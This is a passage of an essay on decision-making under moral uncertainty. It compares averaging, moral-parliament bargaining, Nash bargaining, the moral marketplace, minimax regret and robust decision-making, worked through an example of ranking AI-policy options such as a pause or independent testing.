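Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on every view. This excludes the migraine research and doing nothing. But according to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any scaling rule that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply obey one view will sometimes let an option that nobody chooses affect the result. The essay adds that no such rule is safe from lying, so a colleague who wanted the pause to win could have a reason to misreport how he values options that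 have no chance of winning.

For these three definitions, the raw scores are easier to defend than any of the scores based on the available options. A new proposal doesn't change which outcomes are possible, so the other proposals keep their raw scores. But the adviser must state that she is treating all catastrophes as equally bad, and test what happens if they aren't.

### Fanaticism

The most serious objection to averaging is that a view with very little credence can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who is almost certain that he should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where his money will save a child's life. He has also seen evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a certain religion. He has almost no faith in that religion, but if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more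 valuable than saving a life. When he averages, the tiny credence multiplied by the astronomical value exceeds the expected value of saving the child, so he gives to the Against Hell Foundation. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough good to a modest good for certain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a secular example in which a woman is nearly sure that insects feel nothing. She still spends almost all her time and money on preventing their suffering, because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time.

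Multiplying one column shows how this could happen to the adviser. Let extinction be k times as bad under the extinction definition as a catastrophe is under either of the others. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are

central project = 2k − 3
long pause = 1.6k + 0.6
independent testing = 0.4k + 1.2

and the central project takes first place once k is more than 9. Someone who thinks of extinction as the loss of trillions of future lives, and of disempowerment as a harm to the people alive when it happens, might easily propose a k in the thousands. At a k of 600, the central project would win even if the extinction definition had only 1 per cent of the weight and the others shared the rest equally.

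Hänni and Popper point out that changing k in an average has the same effect as changing a credence. Multiplying the extinction column by 9, for example, gives the same ranking as raising its weight from 0.4 to 6/7. An adviser who has carefully measured her credence at 40 per cent can therefore lose all the benefit of that care if she is vague about k.

The large multiplier could just as well apply to the curtailed-potential column, if the best futures are far better than anything people now imagine. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, multiplying that column by 1.3 is enough to put testing ahead of the pause.

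Averaging over multipliers doesn't solve her problem, because the same uncertainty gives different answers depending on which columns she keeps fixed. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the extinction column needs no multiplier and that it needs one of 100. If she keeps the other two columns fixed, the average multiplier is 50.5 and the central project wins. If she instead keeps the extinction column fixed and divides the others by 1 or by 100, their average multiplier is 0.505. That is equivalent to multiplying extinction by about 2, so the pause wins.

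Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If that means infinitely wrong, no number of lives can outweigh the lie. But Doug should also have a tiny credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so the averages are undefined and the rule can't rank the options.

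MacAskill and Ord argue that Doug should not give absolutism zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change his mind, and he can imagine evidence that should. They suggest instead that he consider a second scale for comparing the two views. If the views agree about the value of saving a life, a lie is infinitely bad by comparison on the absolutist view. If they agree about the badness of a lie, saving ten lives makes up for 100 lies on the utilitarian view (a net gain of 99 once he has told one), but is worth only an infinitesimal amount on the absolutist view. Doug can divide his credence between these two scales. He should then tell the lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on the second scale is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism.

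This gives the sensible answer, but it does so because utilitarianism far outweighs absolutism on one of the scales. The adviser's uncertain multiplier shows how easily the same method could have given the opposite answer.

MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that fanaticism isn't special to moral doubt. People who are certain of their values still face tiny chances of enormous results. Nobody can be completely sure that churchgoing doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven, for instance. Whatever turns out to be the right way to deal with such chances can be used for moral views too. The reply does defend treating the two kinds of doubt alike, but an adviser who has to rank three interventions this month is no better off for knowing that her problem is widespread. (Bargaining methods are more resistant, because multiplying a view's numbers doesn't change the bargain.)

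### Badness without a limit

One proposed way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value, so that a tiny probability of a very good outcome can't dominate a decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers such a ceiling as a possible support for Dichotomy, but argues that a floor, or limit on how bad an outcome can be, is much harder to believe in. In its example, a future civilisation uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Somebody can use a technology that will either end this civilisation painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 per cent. People may disagree about the exact figure, but few would say that the extra victims hardly matter.

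A ceiling without a floor produces fanaticism about bad futures. Recall the future that devotes all 10²² star systems within reach to suffering, and is more than 10²² times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If p is its chance, and survival otherwise leads to a utopia worth 1,

expected value of survival ≈ 1 − p × 10²²

which is negative once p is greater than one in 10²², or about the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. Hardly anyone could claim to be more certain than this that the worst future won't happen.

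This view can affect the adviser's ranking even if she doesn't believe it. Suppose she gives it a thousandth of her credence, and that it flips the signs in the extinction column and multiplies the scores by M, so that the central project scores −5M, the pause −4M and testing −M. If the rest of her credence is still split in the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, testing overtakes the pause when M reaches about 200, and doing nothing beats every intervention when M reaches about 1,600, both far below 10²².

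MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to doubt that value has a low ceiling. Others might conclude that a sensible rule should ignore probabilities as small as one in 10²². But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any rule that avoids fanaticism, or being swayed by tiny chances of enormous stakes, must be "timid". At some point, such a rule has to refuse to accept a slightly smaller chance of a good result, however much better the result becomes.

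A series of trades shows why that is uncomfortable. The first trade makes a good future that is certain to happen ten times better, but multiplies its probability by 0.99. Most people who care about the total amount of good would accept. If they keep accepting the same offer, then after a thousand rounds the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000, and the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times its original size. Someone who accepts every trade has become a fanatic, but anyone who stops must explain why a 1 per cent cut in the probability was worth a tenfold gain in one round and not in the next.

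A ceiling on value would explain it, because the prize can't keep growing tenfold once it is near the ceiling. But MacAskill and Ord note that a ceiling would also make today's choices depend on the past and give bizarre advice to anyone already close to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a mistake at all. The adviser can't settle that either, but she can report the multipliers at which her ranking changes. She can tell a minister that the central project ranks first only if extinction is more than nine times as bad as any other catastrophe, and the minister can then at least argue about whether it is.

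## Bargaining and voting between definitions: the moral parliament

The adviser can avoid the argument about multipliers by not adding up scores from different definitions. Instead, she can imagine that each definition has representatives, work out what deal they would strike, and follow it. The representatives don't need a common unit, just as two people can trade bread for apples without agreeing on a unit of happiness. But she has to specify what happens if they fail to agree, and in the running example her advice depends heavily on that.

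### Bostrom's parliament

Nick Bostrom proposed a *moral parliament* in a blog post of January 2009, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on different issues and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides. Delegates for a theory with few seats can still win on the issues they care about most by giving way on others. Bostrom imagines someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly except for donating some income to research on existential risk.

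Under simple majority voting, small parties would have little to bargain with, because a bloc with 51 per cent of the delegates would never need their votes. So Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Without their knowledge, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person deciding doesn't have to act on the result of a lottery.

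Bostrom presented the moral parliament as a roughly correct metaphor. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, called it under-specified and set out to formalise it with readers' help. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) added detail, and the research group Rethink Priorities has since built a software version. Newberry and Ord favour *proportional-chances voting*, in which each delegate casts one vote and an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Before the vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord also keep Bostrom's trick of having delegates believe that the lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

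Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent in a view on which pigs count but clams don't, 10 per cent in a view on which all animals count, and 20 per cent in an absolute ban on pork. If she followed the view she has most credence in, she would choose the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten of those also strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

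### A parliament on AI policy

The adviser's parliament has 40 delegates for the extinction definition and 30 for each of the others. If they all vote for their favourites, they expect a 40 per cent chance of the central project, 30 per cent of the pause and 30 per cent of testing. The expected scores of this lottery are:

- Extinction: 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = +3.5
- Disempowerment: 0.4 × (−5) + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = +0.7
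- Curtailed potential: 0.4 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.3 × 2 = −2.9

The curtailed-potential delegates would rather do nothing than accept this lottery, but they can't offer a deal that the others would take. We can check this by multiplying each option's three scores by 84, 7 and 41 and adding the results. The total is 180 for the central project, the pause and testing, and 0 for doing nothing, so no mixture of the four can exceed 180. The 40/30/30 lottery already totals 180. A lottery that did better under one definition and no worse under the others would need a higher total, so none exists.

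Since no deal is available, each delegate votes for a favourite, and the central project wins with 40 votes. The adviser would have made the same choice by acting on her favourite definition, but 60 of the delegates think it is worse than doing nothing. This happens partly because Bostrom's trick makes the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, which leaves them no reason to form coalitions. If they knew that the largest vote wins, those 60 could unite behind testing. The extinction delegates, who prefer the pause to testing, could prevent this by joining the disempowerment delegates to give the pause 70 votes.

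The parliament does better when somebody thinks of a new option. Suppose a delegate proposes a pause that lapses after five years unless legislators renew it, with this forecast:

| Option | Extinction | Permanent AI rule | Permanent rule by a few | Permanent stagnation | Open flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsing pause | 6 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 61 |

The temporary pause scores +4, +5 and +1 under the three definitions. It is no delegate's first choice, but it beats the lottery under every definition, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it. Averaging would also choose it, with a total of +3.4 against +2.2 for the long pause. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is also temporary.

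Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can also find compromises that averaging misses, but under proportional-chances voting it lacks this advantage if delegates judge lotteries by their average result. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 10, and a compromise is worth 4 on both. With equal credences, averaging gives the extreme options 5 each and the compromise only 4, although many people would find neither extreme acceptable. Delegates who expect a fair lottery between the extremes also expect 5 each, so they will reject the compromise too.

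Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament's choices can be inconsistent with one another. In the running example, testing beats the central project by 60 votes to 40, and the pause beats testing by 70 to 30. But the central project beats the pause by 40 to 30, because both score −5 under the curtailed-potential definition, so that definition's delegates abstain. An adviser who held votes on two options at a time could make any of the three win by changing the order.

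### The Nash bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and model the bargaining alone. They start from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Each view's gain from an option is how much better the option is than the disagreement point, as that view measures it. The model selects the option, or the lottery over options, with the largest value of

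(gain under view 1)^p₁ × (gain under view 2)^p₂ × … × (gain under view n)^pₙ

where p₁ is the credence in view 1, and so on. It considers only options that leave no view worse off than disagreement.

The mathematician John Nash devised the version without credences in 1950. Multiplying the gains favours even divisions. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a deal that gives two parties gains of 4 each (4 × 4 = 16) beats one that gives them 2 and 6 (2 × 6 = 12). Nash proved that only his formula meets four conditions:

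- Rescaling anybody's numbers doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that wasn't going to win makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version uses credences as exponents, which also fixes the problem of splitting definitions. If the adviser divides the extinction definition into two halves that agree about every option, their exponents of 0.2 each add up to the original 0.4.

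Suppose first that failure to agree means doing nothing. Every gain is then just a score. The central project and the pause each score −5 under at least one definition, so neither can be the whole deal, but a small chance of the pause can be part of one. If q is the chance of the pause and testing gets the rest, the product is

(1 + 3q)^0.4 × (2 + 5q)^0.3 × (2 − 7q)^0.3

The product is about 1.52 with testing alone and peaks at about 1.58 when q is 0.09. So the bargain is about 9 per cent pause and 91 per cent testing, and adding any chance of the central project lowers the product. The expected scores are +1.3, +2.5 and +1.4. Compared with testing alone, the curtailed-potential representative gives up about 0.6 of a point, and the other two each gain a little.

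Doing nothing is one candidate for the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a "random dictator", a lottery in which each view's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that view. For the adviser, this is the 40/30/30 lottery again. No bargain improves on it, so the model returns it. Their third candidate is an "anti-utopia" in which every view gets its lowest available score at once, even if no single option is that bad for every view. The table gives the resulting bargains in per cent.

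| If the representatives fail to agree | Central project | Long pause | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government does nothing | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| Each definition gets its worst score among all four options | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| Each definition gets its worst score, leaving out doing nothing | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| A weighted lottery picks one definition's favourite | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The curtailed-potential representative does best in the first row because he can refuse anything worse than doing nothing. If refusing would leave him at −5, he has to accept a much larger chance of the pause.

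The middle rows differ only in whether doing nothing counts as an option when the anti-utopia is calculated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would leave out hopeless options such as this, as they would when setting a common scale for averaging. Beyond that, they don't think anything settles which disagreement point is correct, because bargaining between theories is only a metaphor and there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree.

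If the adviser adds the lapsing pause to her list, the bargain in every row of the table consists of that pause alone. She may therefore make more progress by drafting a better compromise than by studying disagreement points.

### A nine per cent pause

A donor could split her budget, giving 9 per cent to groups campaigning for a pause and 91 per cent to groups campaigning for testing. If a campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, this split has the same expected scores as a lottery for the whole sum with the same odds.

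A government can't implement nine per cent of a pause. It could impose a much shorter one, but that would be a different policy with its own row in the forecast. A pause of a few months might be too short to let safety research catch up or to cause stagnation.

It could instead hold the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that, when a choice can't be divided, each view gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that view. The representatives may make contracts before the draw. In their example, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One view values the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe.

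| Action | Animals count equally | A canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Toss a coin between the shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

With equal credences, both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the coin toss, so they sign a contract and no draw is necessary.

But sometimes they can't agree on anything. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a view that requires him to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in a view that forbids it. The lottery then gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper also offers a second version, in which the person skips the draw and does whatever it was most likely to select, which here is not pushing.

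This second version would replace the adviser's 9/91 bargain with testing, but it would also replace the 40/30/30 lottery with the central project. If failure to agree leads to a lottery that the government won't hold, she ends up acting on her favourite definition again.

### The moral marketplace

Bargaining suits divisible resources better. Many people who are unsure where to give feel that they should divide their money in proportion to their credences, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away billions on roughly this principle. Averaging rarely supports it. In the paper's example, Jane has 60 per cent credence in a view on which deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a view on which the reverse is true. If d is the percentage she spends on deworming, the average is

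0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

which is highest when she spends everything on deworming.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model can produce a proportional split, but not reliably. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, shows that it does so with either the random dictator or the anti-utopia as the disagreement point if each view's benefit rises linearly with its share of the money. It often doesn't if one view is risk-averse. For example, a view with 60 per cent credence might value its share by the square root, while its rival's benefit rises linearly. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, the first view would get about 50 per cent of the money instead of 60, because its representative would accept a smaller share to avoid the lottery.

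Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional split as the disagreement point. In their *moral marketplace*, each view's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like and trade only if both sides gain. In Jane's case they have nothing to trade, so 60 per cent goes to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

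Trade becomes worthwhile when they would otherwise work against each other. In a case called Procreation, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and to anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. One representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the effects would cancel out. Both views see some good in buying bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues give the values as

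total utilitarianism = 10f − 10c + 3m
anti-natalism = −10f + 10c + 3m

If the representatives each spend half the money on their own programmes, both values are 0. If they put everything into bed nets, both are 3. So they agree to fund bed nets, although neither would do so alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an "Each-We Dilemma", because if each party does what it considers best, together they do worse.

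Now let Jane's credence in total utilitarianism be p. Having no deal is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 to the utilitarian representative, and putting everything into bed nets is worth 3, so the representative prefers no deal when p is above 0.65. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier sketch of the approach, Plant (2022) similarly expects a representative with £1,000 to refuse to compromise with one who has £1.

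The representatives can still make a smaller deal. At p = 0.7, 30 per cent of the total budget on each side cancels out. If they move that 60 per cent into bed nets and leave the other 40 per cent with the fertility programme, total utilitarianism's value rises from 4 to 5.8 and anti-natalism's from −4 to −2.2. Nash's formula gives a deal slightly better for the anti-natalist, with about 34 per cent for fertility and 66 per cent for bed nets.

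Kaczmarek and colleagues leave credences out of the formula because the credences already determine what each view owns. They regard this choice as unimportant for their purposes, but it brings back the problem of splitting views. If Jane divided total utilitarianism into two identical versions, its gain would appear twice in the product, and the fertility programme's share would rise from 34 per cent to about 41 per cent.

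Interventions that help under one definition and do harm under another create the same kind of waste. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to the extinction and curtailed-potential definitions while a government is considering a central project. By spending her whole budget, she could change the chance of a policy by ten percentage points.

| Campaign funded with the whole budget | Extinction definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
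|---|---|---|
| For the central project | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Against the central project | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| For independent testing | +0.1 | +0.2 |

If she divides the money between the two opposed campaigns, they cancel out and she achieves nothing. Both representatives would rather she spent all of it on testing. A foundation whose staff disagree about which outcomes count as a catastrophe could make the same mistake without noticing, if one team funds the merger of AI projects and another funds the people trying to stop it.

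### Large stakes and small vetoes

Because rescaling a view's numbers leaves the bargain unchanged, a representative can't gain influence by claiming that more is at stake.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the protection is incomplete, because a bad enough disagreement point can put even a view with 99 per cent credence in a weak position. Suppose that, relative to the disagreement point, this view's gain is 1,001 from a sensible option and 1,000 from a fanatical one, while the gains for a rival view with 1 per cent credence are 0.001 and 1. Switching to the fanatical option lowers the majority view's factor in the product by about 0.1 per cent but raises the rival's by about 7 per cent (1,000^0.01 ≈ 1.07), so the fanatical option is chosen.

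If failing to agree means doing nothing, even a small credence in a definition can also give its representative a veto. Suppose the adviser drops the curtailed-potential definition and keeps the other two in the same proportions. The representatives then agree on the pause with certainty. If she instead gives the curtailed-potential definition 1 per cent, the pause's share falls to 28 per cent and testing gets the rest, because a share above 2/7 would leave that definition's representative worse off than having no agreement.

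A view on which human extinction would be a gain causes more trouble, because the central project, the pause and testing all make extinction less likely, so its representative would refuse all three. Even if the adviser gave this view only a thousandth of her credence, she would have to do nothing. I think this rules out doing nothing as a disagreement point for anyone who keeps a little credence in every view she can't refute. A lottery would limit such a view to a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, but in the running example the lottery leaves no room for a bargain.

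### Coin-flips and compromises

The Nash formula uses expected scores, so it doesn't distinguish between a real compromise and a gamble with the same averages. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare and is inclined to split his money. The formula can justify the split even when averaging would not, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin, and they conclude that the formula captures the wrong sort of caution.

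The formula also breaks one of the standard axioms of rational choice. A lottery between two equally good options should be no better than either, but the formula can rank the lottery above both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to averaging has to break an axiom of this kind.

Lloyd is less sure that the coin toss is a problem. One possible defence is that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, their total giving would be divided in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The defence also wouldn't help a government, because a country that drew the central project would have no other draws to balance it.

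### Jenny's two choices

The bargain can depend on how many decisions the representatives consider at once, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the *problem of small worlds*. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die and, separately, whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each cell, the first number is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

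| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the representatives bargain over each choice separately, they disagree completely on each, and under the model Jenny should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average value is 0 on both views. If they bargain over the two choices together, the utilitarian concedes the killing, which matters little to him, and gets the money for extinction risk, which matters a lot to him. With the anti-utopia as the disagreement point, Jenny lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, for a value of 9 on both views.

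Bargaining over everything at once would avoid the loss, but nobody can work out a deal covering every decision in a lifetime. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their parliament, and settle for convening it when common sense suggests, for decisions with clear options and real moral stakes. Plant suggests trades over time, as when friends always eat at a vegan restaurant but let the meat-eater choose the bar. A government would find such promises hard to keep, because the next adviser may have different credences and feel no obligation to delegates her predecessor imagined.

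Plain averaging doesn't have this problem as long as the decisions are separable. That is one of the two main reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of averaging in 2019. The other is that the averaging formula is indifferent to coin-flips. They thought the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. In the published version of 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

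Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem with a principle they call *decisionism*, which says that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over both choices together, which gets her the good compromise. She can't decide today on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't try. They also point out that averaging has its own small-worlds problem when it normalises theories to a common scale.

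Decisionism gives a reasonable boundary, but it makes the adviser's ranking depend on when proposals arrive. Suppose she is considering a treaty on dividing up space alongside the three AI interventions. The curtailed-potential representative might accept a long pause in return for the treaty he wants. If the treaty arrives a month later, he has nothing to trade for and blocks the pause, even though the forecast for AI is the same. An adviser who uses bargaining should therefore ask which related decisions are coming and, where the minister can wait, present them together.

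## Choosing what holds up under every definition: minimax regret and robust decision-making

The Nash bargain requires a disagreement point and a credence in each definition, and the adviser may not trust her figures for either. She can instead look for an option that does tolerably well under every definition, without saying how likely each is to be right.

### The best worst case and the smallest regret

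The simplest such rule is maximin, which Bostrom contrasted with maxipok. It means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for doing nothing, −5 for the central project, −5 for the long pause and +1 for independent testing, so she chooses testing.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a book of 1950. As Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later and objected that considering only worst cases was too pessimistic. He proposed the rule now known as *minimax regret*. An option's *regret* under a definition is how far it falls short of the best option available under that definition:

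regret = best available score − the option's score

The adviser notes each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which that figure is smallest.

| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Central project | 0 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Long pause | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Independent testing | 4 | 5 | 0 | **5** |

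She chooses testing again. If she is a donor and can split her money, she can do better by giving 5/12 to the pause and 7/12 to testing, which keeps her largest expected regret at about 2.9 (taking regret as proportional to the money). *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar pattern for choices between treating people and leaving them alone. Minimizing the largest regret means mixing the two options when the evidence leaves open whether the treatment helps or harms, and choosing only one of them once the evidence settles the direction.

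*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. The adviser's decision is one of those cases, since both rules lead her to choose testing. If she removes testing from the list, she would do nothing under maximin, because doing nothing scores 0 and the pause's worst score is −5. She would still do nothing if the pause scored +40, +70 and −0.1. Under minimax regret she would choose the pause, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

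This bias towards doing nothing can rule out any change. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are under the present policy and which of them prefer a new one, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. In the worst case, the winners gain almost nothing and the losers lose everything, so a planner who follows maximin keeps the present policy whatever the vote. With welfare measured from 0 to 1, a planner who follows minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share of people who prefer it exceeds average welfare under the present one. For example, if average welfare is 0.6, a 61 per cent vote is enough.

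Maximin's ranking can also depend on whether options are compared by their scores or by their chances of an acceptable outcome. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) give the name "bonus invariance" to the principle that adding a constant to a whole column shouldn't change the choice, since the decision-maker gets that bonus whatever she does. Maximin violates this principle. The adviser's scores are changes from the baseline, and she could just as well use each option's chance of an acceptable outcome, which adds 90, 70 and 60 to the three columns. Suppose the pause that lapses after five years unless legislators renew it has a stagnation risk of 13.5 per cent instead of 14. It then scores +4, +5 and +1.5, so maximin ranks it above testing, whose worst score is +1. If the adviser uses chances of an acceptable outcome, maximin ranks testing higher, because its lowest chance is 62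 per cent and the pause's is 61.5 per cent.

If she applies maximin to those chances, she ends up following the curtailed-potential definition alone, because it counts everything the other two count and so every option looks worst under it. Minimax regret avoids this because subtracting each column's best score cancels any constant added to the whole column.

### An option that nobody would choose

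Minimax regret has a worse defect of its own. Suppose a colleague proposes a world authority that polices all computing. It cuts extinction and permanent AI rule to 1 per cent each, but it raises permanent rule by a few to 48 per cent and stagnation to 20, which leaves 30 for open flourishing. Its scores are +9, −20 and −30. If the adviser averaged, she would need about 84 per cent credence in the extinction definition before the authority came first, and her range for that credence stops at 50. The proposal still changes her answer:

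| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Central project | 4 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Long pause | 5 | 0 | 7 | **7** |
| Independent testing | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| World authority | 0 | 27 | 32 | 32 |

Testing and the pause are unchanged, but she now prefers the pause. She can't use the dominance check to remove the authority either, because no other option scores as well under the extinction definition.

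John Milnor set out the standard list of conditions for rules of this kind, starting with *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951). Minimax regret fails the condition he called *row adjunction*, which requires that adding an option not change the ranking of the existing ones. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, points out that minimax regret also violates a strong form of dominance. For example, a cheaper testing scheme that scores 0, +2 and +2 is worse than the original under one definition and no better under the others, but the rule rates them equal because both have a largest regret of 5. Maximin violates the same principle because it ignores every score above the worst.

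A supporter of minimax regret could accept that the ranking depends on the list. If the authority really is available, choosing testing gives up an eight-point reduction in extinction risk. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats this dependence as the sign that a person is choosing without settled probabilities. But a ministry has to worry about who writes the list, because an official who wants the pause can get it by submitting a proposal he expects everyone to reject. An adviser who uses the rule should therefore fix her list before computing any regrets, and report the ranking with and without the most extreme entry.

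The Laplace rule, which gives every possibility equal weight, also doesn't require her to choose weights, but its ranking can change with how she divides the definitions. On the original list, the pause averages +2 and testing about +1.7. If she splits the curtailed-potential definition into two versions that give the same scores, each of the four definitions gets a quarter of the weight. The pause then falls to +0.25, and testing comes first with +1.75.

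Critics of the Laplace rule regard this as fatal. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rival has trouble too, and his proof needs only three options:

| Option | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Copy of definition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without C and the copied definition, A and B are mirror images, so someone with no idea which definition is right should be indifferent between them. If copying a definition makes no difference, she is still indifferent when the third column is added. B and C are also mirror images, with the first and third columns swapped, so she is indifferent between those too. A is therefore as good as C, even though C is never worse than A and is better in the middle column. Anyone who wants to keep dominance, symmetry, row adjunction and consistent ranking has to let the ranking depend on how the definitions are divided.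 Splitting a definition's credence whenever the definition is split avoids the contradiction, because B and C are then no longer mirror images, but it also brings back weights on the definitions.

### Robust decision-making at RAND

Another response is to stop looking for a formula that picks the best option. Lempert and Popper trace *robust decision-making* to work at RAND in the early 1990s on problems including climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Nobody could supply credible probabilities for either. The method uses computers to test plans against many possible futures without trying to predict which one will happen. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) frame the question as which actions today can best bring about a desirable future.

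An analyst goes round the following loop, usually more than once:

1. Propose some options and say what would count as success.
2. Run each option over a large number of combinations of assumptions.
3. Find out what the cases in which an option fails have in common.
4. Redesign the option to deal with those cases, and run it again.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, explains the idea with the board game Othello. If a player plans a whole game around her opponent's most likely moves, the plan fails as soon as the opponent makes an unlikely one. She could instead test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in a few billion simulated games. If the strategy does badly in endgames, she can start the game with it while her team works on the endgame.

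The adviser can do a small version of this by varying the weights on the definitions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a precedent in climate economics, in which Iverson applied minimax regret while varying both the climate's sensitivity and the weights on environmental and growth objectives. The adviser calculates each intervention's weighted average score for every combination of three weights that add up to 1. The pause ranks first in about 55 per cent of the combinations, testing in about 40 per cent and the central project in about 4 per cent. If she keeps to her own ranges of 0.3 to 0.5 for the extinction definition and 0.2 to 0.4 for each of the others, the pause ranks first in about 81 per cent and testing in the rest.

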